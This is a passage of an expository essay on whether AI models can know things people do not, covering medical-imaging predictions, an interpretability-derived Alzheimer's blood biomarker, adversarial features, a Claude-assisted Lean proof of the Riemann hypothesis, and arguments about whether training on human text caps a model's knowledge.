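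In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs of the retina from 284,335 patients. The networks learned to predict a patient's age to within about three years, and sex with an AUC of 0.97. The result for sex was more surprising, because *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites evidence that ophthalmologists cannot tell a patient's sex from these photographs better than chance.

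Here, the area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen man's photograph a higher score for "male" than a randomly chosen woman's. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. AUC is easy to confuse with accuracy. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes this result, an AUC of 0.97, as 97% accuracy. If men's and women's scores follow bell curves of equal width, that AUC corresponds to an accuracy of about 91%.

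Other groups have repeated the finding with somewhat lower scores. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.93, or 0.95 for both eyes combined. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* describes a network whose accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from an outside source, so part of what it had learned was specific to its training data.

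Poplin and colleagues made heatmaps of the regions that mattered for each prediction. For sex, these mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. But the heatmaps don't explain why a region mattered, and they came from smaller, weaker networks that the researchers trained just to produce them.

Yamashita and colleagues started instead from features people can measure. They combined 42 measurements of each photograph, such as the angles of blood vessels and the colour around the disc, in a simple statistical model that identified sex with 80.4% accuracy. Women's discs were more oval, their vessels ran closer to the centre of vision, and the area around the disc was greener. Even so, Yamashita and colleagues call the features behind the networks' predictions "elusive".

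Delavari and colleagues (2023) went furthest toward turning the networks' knowledge into human knowledge. They studied heatmaps from a network of their own, made 14 guesses about how male and female retinas differ, and tested them on new photographs. Nine held up in the first test and five in a second. The five included a longer network of blood vessels and a darker area around the optic disc in men. The researchers then taught these signs to 26 ophthalmologists, who had been no better than chance at identifying a patient's sex and did much better afterwards. This is clearer evidence that people can learn from a network than the chess grandmasters' lessons, because a patient's sex can be checked without relying on the network. The signs people have found so far probably don't account for everything the best networks use.

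### Race in an X-ray

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) found that ordinary networks could predict patients' self-reported race with an AUC of 0.91–0.99 from X-rays, 0.87–0.96 from chest CT scans, and 0.81 from mammograms. Radiologists generally believe this is close to impossible. The ability also carried over to other hospitals. In *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, networks trained on one collection of chest X-rays scored 0.96–0.98 on the others.

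Race is a social category, and Gichoya and colleagues treat it as one, so the networks must be detecting something correlated with it. The researchers tested the obvious candidates by trying to predict race from each one without the image.

| Information used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | above 0.95 |
| Chest X-ray without the information on bone density | 0.945–0.960 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
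| Diagnoses alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |

None of the candidate explanations predicted race nearly as well as the images did. The networks also did well when Gichoya and colleagues trained them on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment. In most cases, the networks predicted race nearly as well from one-ninth of an image as from the whole. A network could even predict race from X-rays filtered so heavily that a person could see no anatomy in them. The researchers concluded that the information is spread over the whole image, but they did not identify it.

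Researchers still can't fully explain how networks predict race from chest X-rays, but William Lotter (2024) found that the predictions depend partly on how the hospital took and processed the image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could accurately predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, and that this ability carried over between institutions. Race was harder to predict, and the networks seemed to infer it from other characteristics that differ between racial groups. The heart is known to change with age and to differ between the sexes, but standard measurements of it barely vary with race.

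A network can learn information about a patient's race without being trained to predict it. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained only to detect disease, froze its weights, and trained a new final layer to predict race from its activations. This layer, in effect a probe, reached an AUC of 0.86. As with any probe, its success does not show that the network used race in its diagnoses. But if the network did, and misdiagnosed Black patients as a result, a radiologist looking at the same images would have no way to notice.

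### Alzheimer's disease in a blood sample

Dying cells release pieces of DNA into the blood, and the lengths of the pieces reflect how the cells packed their DNA. About 147 letters of DNA wind around each spool of proteins, and about 20 more lie next to it. Enzymes tend to cut between spools, so the most common length is about 167 letters.

Prima Mente, a biotechnology company, trained a model called Pleiades on human DNA, including such fragments. According to Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026), Pleiades has 7 billion weights and learned from 1.9 trillion tokens. Each token is either one letter of DNA or a methyl group, a chemical tag that helps control which genes are active. The model learned to predict the next token and later to reconstruct sequences.

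To detect Alzheimer's disease, Prima Mente's researchers added a classifier and trained it on more than 30 billion fragments from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease. The two groups were similar in age and sex. The researchers kept only fragments from parts of the genome where methylation differs between relevant types of cell. The classifier combined the activations for these fragments into a summary of each region, then combined those summaries into one for each person.

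Researchers at Goodfire and Prima Mente then looked for what drove the diagnosis, expecting it to be methylation. Probes could read both methylation and fragment length from Pleiades' last layer, so probing alone didn't show which one the classifier relied on. The researchers therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the layer and calculated how strongly each of its features influenced the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely tracked fragment length.

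Goodfire also reports that the activations for different lengths form a U-shaped curve, and argues that the model represents the biologically important lengths of 147 and 167 with special precision. This evidence is hard to assess because Goodfire describes the curvature at 167 as a minimum in one passage and a peak in another.

The researchers next built a classifier simple enough for a person to read. They took seven measures of fragment length, such as the median and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions, which gave 2,478 candidates. They replaced each value with its rank within the same person, so that a shift affecting all of someone's fragments equally would cancel out. Then they repeated the selection of useful measures on 100 random resamplings of the training group and kept the 11 that came up at least 90 times. The result has the form

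*p* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ), where *s* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₁₁*x*₁₁.

Here *p* is the estimated probability of Alzheimer's, each *x* is one of the 11 measures, and *b* and the *w*'s are 12 numbers set by training, compared with 7 billion in Pleiades.

On 25 people from a separate study, the simple classifier had an AUC of 0.78. Similar classifiers built from methylation or from the types of cell that shed the DNA scored 0.55 and 0.54, and one that used all three kinds of information scored 0.84. The final classifier was no better than chance on people with Parkinson's disease, so it was not detecting brain disease in general.

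With 25 people, these numbers are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the score of 0.78 runs from 0.56, barely better than guessing, to 0.95. The interval for methylation, 0.29 to 0.79, overlaps it widely, so their ranking could change in a larger group. Goodfire also judged the simple classifier by how well it separated patients from healthy people, not by how closely it matched Pleiades. The result is evidence that fragment length carries information about the disease, but it doesn't establish that 11 measures capture what Pleiades learned.

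Both companies benefit if the finding holds. Goodfire offers to interpret other companies' models. On its page for prospective clients, *Uncharted discoveries, unlocked from the models you built*, it calls this "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. Prima Mente is developing Pleiades as a diagnostic tool. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that the model is in a clinical study at 15 British sites and detected early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's with an 89% success rate, or 97% when combined with protein tests. Those rates are for the full model, not the simple classifier.

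### How new the biomarker was

Researchers had studied the lengths of DNA fragments in the blood for years in other diseases. *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* calls length one of the most studied features of this DNA and notes that fragments from tumours are generally shorter than normal ones. *Early detection of multiple cancer types using multidimensional cell-free DNA fragmentomics* (2025) describes a blood test, based partly on fragment patterns, that detected 87.4% of cancers and gave a false alarm for 2.2% of people without cancer. *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients* (Cui, Du and colleagues, 2020) compared 48 stroke patients with 20 healthy people.

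A small study from 2020 had already found that Alzheimer's patients had fewer DNA fragments of about 166 and 500 letters than healthy older people, according to a September 2025 review, *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* (Liu, Li and colleagues). Goodfire's later description of the biomarkers as "previously-unknown" is therefore too strong. Its original, narrower claim that nobody had applied fragment patterns to Alzheimer's systematically is easier to defend.

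Other researchers have found similar signals without a large model. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, the record of a public dataset, reports that Alzheimer's disease could be detected from fragment patterns in a group of 645 people. *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis and other diseases* (Annapragada, Foda and colleagues, 2026) reports fragment changes across a range of illnesses in a study of 1,576 people. These findings make the Alzheimer's signal more believable, and less of a discovery made by a machine alone. Through Pleiades, researchers who expected methylation to matter were led to a quantity that others already knew how to measure. Goodfire describes this use of interpretability as "hypothesis triage", which seems about right.

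### Genomes and proteins

Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, learned to predict the next letter in genomes from every domain of life. Its developers and Goodfire applied a sparse autoencoder to it and found features for the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes, for sites where regulatory proteins attach, and for common shapes in proteins, although the model was trained only on DNA. One feature responded both to viral DNA inserted into bacterial genomes and to the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria keep as a record of past infections. Goodfire also found that the model's activations for different species lie on a curved surface that reflects the tree of life.

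People already knew all of this biology. Evo 2 learned it independently, but the researchers recognised the features by comparing them with existing labels, much as others had done with AlphaZero's chess concepts. Some predictions built on such models go beyond existing labels. Goodfire worked with the Mayo Clinic to interpret a genomics model and predict which genetic variants cause disease. It reports state-of-the-art results on 839,000 variants in ClinVar, a public database, and has released predictions for all 4.2 million variants in the database. Some of these predictions may turn out to be new medical knowledge, but someone has to confirm them first.

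Protein models give similar results. In InterPLM, Simon and Zou applied sparse autoencoders to ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences, and found up to 2,548 interpretable features per layer. These matched as many as 143 known concepts, such as binding sites. In one case, a feature for a motif biologists already knew was active on a protein that lacked the corresponding label in the main database. Another database confirmed that the protein had the motif.

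ESM-2 can also predict which parts of a protein touch when it folds. Parts that touch tend to change together during evolution, and Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the model makes its predictions using stored statistics about which short stretches of sequence occur in such pairs. This is a simpler explanation than the model having learned some physics. The stored statistics are useful knowledge about proteins, but they are closer to a large table than to a theory of folding.

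Some of the biological designs these models generated have worked in laboratory tests. King and colleagues (2025) used Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built about 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. One of the working viruses packed its DNA with a protein from a distant relative. ESM3, a successor to ESM-2, designed a glowing protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one. The models must have learned a good deal about which sequences work. But the researchers got these results from the models' outputs, not by finding a principle in their weights, so biologists still have to work out why the new viruses and protein function.

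### Patterns that people cannot see

The retina and X-ray networks rely on patterns that people cannot see, or could not until someone pointed them out. An experiment with ordinary pictures shows that this is common. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) studied a known weakness of image classifiers. Carefully chosen pixel changes, too small for a person to notice, can make a network classify a picture of a dog as a cat. Most researchers had regarded this as a malfunction, but Ilyas and colleagues suspected that the changes contained real information about cats.

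"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines two properties of a feature. Let *y* be +1 for a cat and −1 for anything else, and let *f*(*x*) be the value of the feature for picture *x*, scaled to average zero. The feature is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero, which means that its value tends to be higher for cats than for other things. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an opponent makes the worst possible small change to every picture. Suppose the average is 0.2 and changes too small to see can lower it by 0.5. The feature is then useful but not robust, because those changes can bring the average down to −0.3.

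The researchers took a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories and altered each one until a trained network put it in a different, randomly chosen category. They then gave each picture the new category as its label. A picture of a dog with invisible changes toward "cat" was now labelled "cat", so the labels looked like nonsense to a person. A new network trained only on these pictures classified 63.3% of unaltered pictures correctly. Chance would give 10%, and a network trained normally scored 95.3%.

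In a harder version, each category was always given the same wrong label, so all the dogs, for example, were labelled "horse". Anything the new network learned from the visible shape of a dog would lead it to label real dogs as horses. It still labelled 43.7% of ordinary pictures correctly, so it must have learned from the invisible changes, and these must match something in unaltered pictures.

Some of these weaknesses are malfunctions, however. In a published reply, Preetum Nakkiran constructed changes to pictures that fool a network but from which a new network learns nothing. The test pictures also came from the same collection as the training pictures, so a pattern could hold throughout the collection because of how people gathered, shrank or compressed the images, and have nothing to do with cats.

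In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that an inscrutable pattern learned by a network may be an artefact rather than a discovery or noise. An artefact arises from the interaction between the world and the instrument that records or processes it. The bright discs of lens flare in a photograph, for example, are not objects in the scene, but someone who understands how lenses produce them can use them to work out where the sun was. Discarding such patterns may therefore waste information, even though taking them at face value may mislead.

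On this view, prediction alone does not show whether a network has found a fact about its subject. Delavari and colleagues' measurements of blood vessels show that at least part of the signal in the retina is anatomical. The signal for race in X-rays seems more mixed, since Lotter traced some of it to how hospitals produce the images.

### The signature of a hospital

Researchers can easily mistake an artefact for a discovery if it correlates with a disease. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. A network could identify which institution an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, helped by details such as the metal markers that staff place beside the patient.

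A network trained to detect pneumonia had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the two institutions that supplied its training data, but only 0.815 on patients from a third. Knowing only which of the first two institutions a patient came from was enough for an AUC of 0.861. The rule simply ranked every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every patient from the other institution.

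If nobody had known about the difference between the hospitals, researchers examining such a network might have found a feature that predicted pneumonia in new patients and changed the network's diagnosis when altered. The feature would have met all three criteria for a representation, because the network does represent something and use it. But those criteria concern only the model, so researchers can't use them to distinguish a sign of disease from a sign of a particular hospital. To do that, they have to study the hospitals and the patients.

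The lengths of DNA fragments could be a signature of this kind. Liu, Li and colleagues point out that fragment length depends on the type of tube that holds the blood, how long the blood stands before processing, and possibly repeated freezing and thawing. A meal also changes it within half an hour. If a clinic drew patients' blood in the morning and healthy volunteers' blood after lunch, fragment length could predict who had Alzheimer's even if it were unrelated to the disease.

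Goodfire acknowledges that the signal might come from such differences. Ranking the values within each person removes a shift that affects all regions equally, but not one that affects some regions more than others. Testing on a separate group protects better, unless both studies handled patients' blood differently from everyone else's. A stronger test would process all the samples identically, in random order, with staff who did not know which came from patients. If the signal remained, biologists would still have to find out why the disease changes the way DNA breaks.

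## Proofs found by AI that no one has read through

A network that detects Alzheimer's disease from a blood sample may instead be detecting how a clinic handled the sample, and only evidence from outside the network can show which. By contrast, a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof against fixed rules of logic, so people can be almost certain that a theorem is true and still have no idea why. Philosophers and mathematicians were arguing about whether certainty without understanding is good enough long before AI found any proofs.

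### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. If some maps needed five colours, there would be a smallest such map, with the fewest countries. Appel and Haken listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, at least one of which must appear in that map. They then showed that if a map needing five colours contains one of these arrangements, some smaller map also needs five, which contradicts the assumption that the first map was the smallest. The outline is easy to follow, but checking the arrangements took about 1,200 hours of computer time, and nobody could repeat the work by hand.

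In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians had always expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person could go through it from beginning to end and be convinced. Accepting the four-color theorem, he argued, meant relying partly on a computer experiment. He imagined Martian mathematicians whose community includes a genius called Simon. At first Simon publishes ordinary proofs, but later he begins to write that a proof is too long to print and that he has checked it. Eventually the Martians accept "Simon says" as a justification.

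Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied in 1980 that people survey proofs to check them, but that a proof doesn't have to be surveyable to be a proof. On the question of certainty, Teller's view has held up well. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof in a formal language, so that a small general-purpose checker could verify every step. By then, other mathematicians had cut the list to 633 arrangements. But all known proofs still depend on many cases, and many mathematicians feel that they don't know why four colours are enough.

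### Seventeen million lines

Under the Riemann hypothesis, all zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on the line in the complex plane where the real part is ½, apart from some well-understood ones. This limits how far the number of primes can differ from a smooth estimate. For example, there are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the usual estimate is about 78,628, which is 130 too many. The hypothesis implies that the error at that point is at most about 550, and that this limit grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number up to which primes are counted.

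On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released the proof he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean code, with almost no comments and no accompanying paper. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the number of theorems and lemmas at around 819,000.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities published *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Volunteers had confirmed that Lean's library states the hypothesis correctly, that the code compiles, that its final theorem exactly matches the library's statement, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof. Two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo, which found no errors in the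 1,484,729 declarations on which the main theorems depend.

Nobody has to take the word of Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude, since anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check. Proofs that people can read are not necessarily less likely to contain errors. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), readers using AI models had reported problems in the draft within about eight hours.

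McBurnett (2026) writes in *After the heroes* that no human has read through Alpöge's original code, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Maier wrote on 23 November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, requires more than a successful check: publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

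### What people can explain so far

The outline of the argument is already fairly clear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into three steps.

Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to the count of primes up to *x*. If the zero has real part β, the wave's height grows like *x*^β. The first step of the proof sets an upper limit of *x*^(½ + 9ε) on certain sums over primes, where ε can be as small as one likes. This limit holds throughout stretches from some large number *Y* to *Y*^(3/2). The second step shows that a zero to the right of the line, with β = 0.6 for instance, would break such a limit. The third step uses the known fact that zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, so if there are none on the right, there are none on the left.

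Mathematicians understand the second and third steps well, and nearly all the difficulty is in the first. Maier explains that the first step derives from a method Stepanov used to prove a similar statement about curves over finite number systems. The method relies on polynomials that vanish many times at the same point, as (*x* − 3)² vanishes twice at 3. A polynomial of degree 100 can have up to 100 zeros, but if it vanishes ten times at each one, it can have at most ten. Requiring a polynomial to vanish many times at each point therefore tightly limits the number of points.

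Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of multiplicity. The decisive idea, which Alpöge credits to Claude, was to imitate multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. The chain's length grows like the square root of the sum's length, so a sum over a million numbers needs a chain of about a thousand lifts. The idea is a poor candidate for an alien concept, because specialists can recognise it as a new use of familiar tools even though they have not yet worked through its consequences.

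By 22 November, Michael Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide with the help of AI tools from three companies. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. The guide shows how the parts of the argument fit together, but readers still have to trust the Lean code for the hard part.

AI-written guides also need checking. According to Torres's summary of their paper, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying an OpenAI result on fluid flow does not match the written proof. A guide to the Riemann proof could similarly be clear and persuasive but describe a different argument from the one the computer checked.

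### Length and difficulty

Alpöge first said there was no paper because a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called this figure a "joke" and said the true length was 60,000 pages. He had made the text long on purpose, since he could not produce anything readable anyway, and guessed that most of it was unnecessary.

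The code was also far longer than it had to be. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, describes two attempts to shorten it. Volunteers first used software to delete code that the final theorems did not use. This removed at most about 8% of the code, and the shortened version never compiled. Then Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic rewrote the whole proof with Claude. On 25 November they released a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000 lines, with documentation. Rubinstein's group confirmed the next day that the compact edition proves the same five theorems.

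The original proof therefore used nearly all of its lines, even though more than 99% of them were unnecessary. The volunteers had found that the final argument took up 6.6% of the proof and that the rest built tools for it, including established theories that Lean's library lacked. If that share refers to lines, the final argument was about 15 times as long as the entire compact edition.

Someone who read one line a minute for eight hours a day would need nearly a century to finish the original and about five months to finish the compact edition. Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, using the ratio of code to prose implied by Alpöge's joke. With the figure of 60,000 pages, the same calculation gives about 310. Neither number is reliable, because the compact code probably packs more mathematics into each line than the original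 does.

Formal proofs are long partly because they spell out steps that people leave unsaid, so even a result that is easy to understand can have a long proof. In *Principia Mathematica*, an attempt to derive mathematics from pure logic whose first volume appeared in 1910, Whitehead and Russell take more than 300 pages to reach the proposition from which 1 + 1 = 2 follows.

Some proofs may be long because there is no simpler reason why the result is true. In 2016 Heule, Kullmann and Marek used a computer to show that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², but that the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. The proof took up about 200 terabytes. It works through an enormous number of cases, and there may be no reason for the number 7,825 beyond the fact that every case fails. A proof's length after people have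 tried hard to simplify it is better evidence of whether it can be understood than its original length. The Riemann proof had shrunk more than two-hundredfold within a week, and no one knows how much shorter it can get.

### Results that people took over quickly

People have understood several other AI results much faster. One concerns the 3SUM problem, which asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. Simple methods take about *n*² steps, and computer scientists had long assumed that no method could lower the exponent below 2. They had made a similar assumption about the exponent of 3 for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of *n* places. An internal Anthropic model found a proof that both assumptions are false. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026), which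 lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the lower exponent would save only about 1% of the steps, so the result matters much more for theory than for speed.

In the same month, OpenAI published a method for multiplying two large *n* × *n* matrices in about *n*^2.25 operations. Decades of human work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. Outside researchers have since proved for themselves that the method works. This is stronger evidence that people understand the method than a successful computer check, because the researchers had to construct the argument.

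Anthropic also describes an earlier result about the zeta function, which Claude found as a by-product of an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, studied the result to understand what was new and how it related to previous work, while Claude and another employee produced a Lean version.

Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three proofs by how far people have "digested" them. The first shows that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can break down in a finite time, and it has a readable paper. The second shows the same for fluids with friction. Its strategy is clear, but the paper needs rewriting. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis ranks last. All three involved Alpöge and heavy use of AI, so the ranking is weak evidence that one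 of them contains stranger ideas than the others. It could equally reflect how much work people had put into each write-up and how much background each proof requires.

### What mathematicians want from a proof

In September 2026, two months before the Riemann proof, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medalists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

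Solving a famous problem used to be a fairly good proxy for new understanding, since the person who solved it usually had to understand something new along the way. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s established a link between two areas of number theory, and specialists value that link more than the theorem. An AI system can produce a proof without anyone learning anything like that. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) summarises a post of 3 September in which Tao described an extreme case, where a company runs the entire search in private and the problem is technically solved, but mathematics gains almost nothing.

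One reply is that a clear explanation can come later. Alpöge expects the proof to become much simpler, and plans to write it up properly and give talks about it. Tao also expects people to digest it eventually, and notes that they can at least ask a human author. The first week's events support this reply, particularly since Claude helped shorten the proof as well as find it. In a lecture that summer, which McBurnett quotes, Tao proposed giving less credit for being first and more for exposition, refereeing and the work by which a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof".

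But the Riemann hypothesis is the most famous problem in mathematics, and hundreds of people wanted to help. Torres notes that OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt. There may not be enough interested specialists to explain them all, even if each one is well within human understanding. The medallists' worry is therefore more serious for most AI results than for the Riemann result.

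### Where the knowledge is

The weights of the model that found the proof must hold a lot of mathematics. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Alpöge had not mastered large parts of that number theory, so he could not have supplied it all himself.

In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador instead emphasises search, comparing Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by looking further ahead than any person could. Zador points out that the proof seems to have needed no new kind of mathematics. The comparison with Deep Blue is only partly right, because a chess position usually has a few dozen legal moves, while a mathematical argument can continue in endlessly many ways, almost none of which lead to a proof. A search therefore needs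 good judgement about what to try, which has to come from the weights or from a person.

Alpöge and Claude both contributed to the proof, which took about six weeks, from early October to mid-November. Alpöge chose the simpler problem that served as a template and steered Claude toward the right generalisation, and Claude supplied the chain of theta lifts and most of the technical detail. Researchers could test how much the weights contained at the start by asking the same model for the key idea without giving it time to explore, much as others measured AlphaZero's strength with its search turned off. If it failed, the weights would have held the ingredients of the proof and some skill in combining them, but not the proof itself.

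The finished proof is in the Lean files. Finding it did not add it to the model's weights, because weights stay fixed while a model is in use. If Anthropic deleted the model, the theorem would be just as secure, and mathematicians could still study the proof. If someone asked the model about the Riemann hypothesis in a new conversation without those files, it would have to start again from the knowledge stored in its weights in October.

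## Whether training on human writing limits what a model can know

Nearly all the number theory in Claude's weights came, directly or indirectly, from texts that people wrote. Some critics have concluded from this kind of dependence that a language model can never know more than people do. The Riemann proof looks like a counterexample, but it does not settle whether imitation alone limits what a model can know, because Anthropic does not train Claude only to imitate human writing.

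### The ceiling argument

According to the argument for a limit, language models learn from data that people produced, and a model that fitted these data perfectly would write whatever a person would have written. People can write down only what they know, so it seems to follow that even a perfect model would know no more than people do.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has defended a version of the view that training on human writing limits what a model can know. In a 2023 paper quoted in The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, he wrote that language models "operate over 'fossilized' outputs of human language" and lack models of the world. On this view, more text and larger networks will only produce better approximations of what people already know.

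A reader commenting on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a 2023 forum post by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, gave a more concrete version. Suppose a company trained a future model on every chess game between people but none played by computers. To predict Magnus Carlsen's moves, the model would need a brilliant understanding of chess, but it would be learning to play like Carlsen. Stockfish, a chess program built to win, would easily beat it.

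Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a mathematical version. Suppose *k* experts answer questions, and each question goes to an expert chosen at random. A model that fits the answers perfectly gives answer *y* to question *x* the average of the experts' probabilities:

*f̄*(*y*|*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ *fᵢ*(*y*|*x*).

If the model then answers at random according to these probabilities, its score is the average of the experts' scores. A model trained on the answers of three experts who get 50%, 60% and 70% of questions right would get 60% right, which is worse than the best of them. The proof is sound, but two differences in practice affect how well a model can score. Real experts mostly answer questions in their own field, and a model does not have to answer at random.

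### Predicting and imitating

In reply to the ceiling argument, Yudkowsky argued that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. The internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Anyone can write such a line by multiplying two primes, such as 8,089 and 9,973. A model given only the product, 80,671,597, must factor it to predict the rest of the line. For primes with hundreds of digits, nobody has published a practical way to do this on an ordinary computer.

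Yudkowsky's factoring example shows that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement after a model has reached human ability, though he did not expect language models to factor large numbers. Less artificial texts can also be harder to predict than to write. A model that predicts the results section of a paper has to work out what would happen in the experiment, while the scientists only have to report what happened. The model must also predict paragraphs that people spent hours writing, with a fixed amount of computation per token.

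Predicting some texts well takes more skill or knowledge than the people who typed them had. The internet contains many games between chess engines, and predicting their moves well takes an engine's skill, even if a person copied them out. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of Tycho Brahe, the 16th-century astronomer who recorded the position of Mars night after night but never discovered the laws of its motion. A model trained to predict Brahe's next entry would do better if it found a regularity that he had missed.

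So people can write down more than they know. Brahe's journal contained evidence of elliptical orbits before anyone knew of them. A model trained on the journal would not necessarily learn Newton's laws, since the transformer trained on simulated solar systems predicted orbits almost perfectly without learning them.

A model may not learn everything that its training rewards. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, one commenter imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which is extremely hard. But a program that wins only a third of its games has learned nothing about encryption, however hard it is to play perfectly. Another commenter pointed out that a model has limited resources and will improve where improvement is easiest, so predicting someone's random mistakes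 may never be worth the effort.

A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* rightly complained that the title makes a claim about what the models are, while the argument supports only a claim about their training task. Yudkowsky's argument refutes the view that training on human data must limit a model to human ability, but it gives little idea of how far above that level any real model will get.

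In a related reply to Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano pointed out that a model might do its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or might do that thinking by predicting what a person would say. The training objective alone does not determine which happens. One test would be to ask a model to forecast the outcome of a news story directly, and then to ask it to continue the thoughts of a person reasoning step by step about the same story. If the second method gives better forecasts, part of the model's ability comes from copying human steps of reasoning, which work for the model for the same reasons they work for people.

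Christiano agreed that a near-perfect predictor would be far cleverer than people, but expected AI to transform the world well before any model came close to predicting that well. The success of written reasoning suggests that copying human reasoning steps has been important. But a model that takes those steps faster and with fewer errors could get further than the people it copied.

### Five ways to beat the people one imitates

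In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023), the economist Tom Cunningham explains how a model could beat people by imitating them, even if its predictions are far from perfect. He describes five mechanisms: noise, specialisation, interpolation, priors and tacit knowledge.

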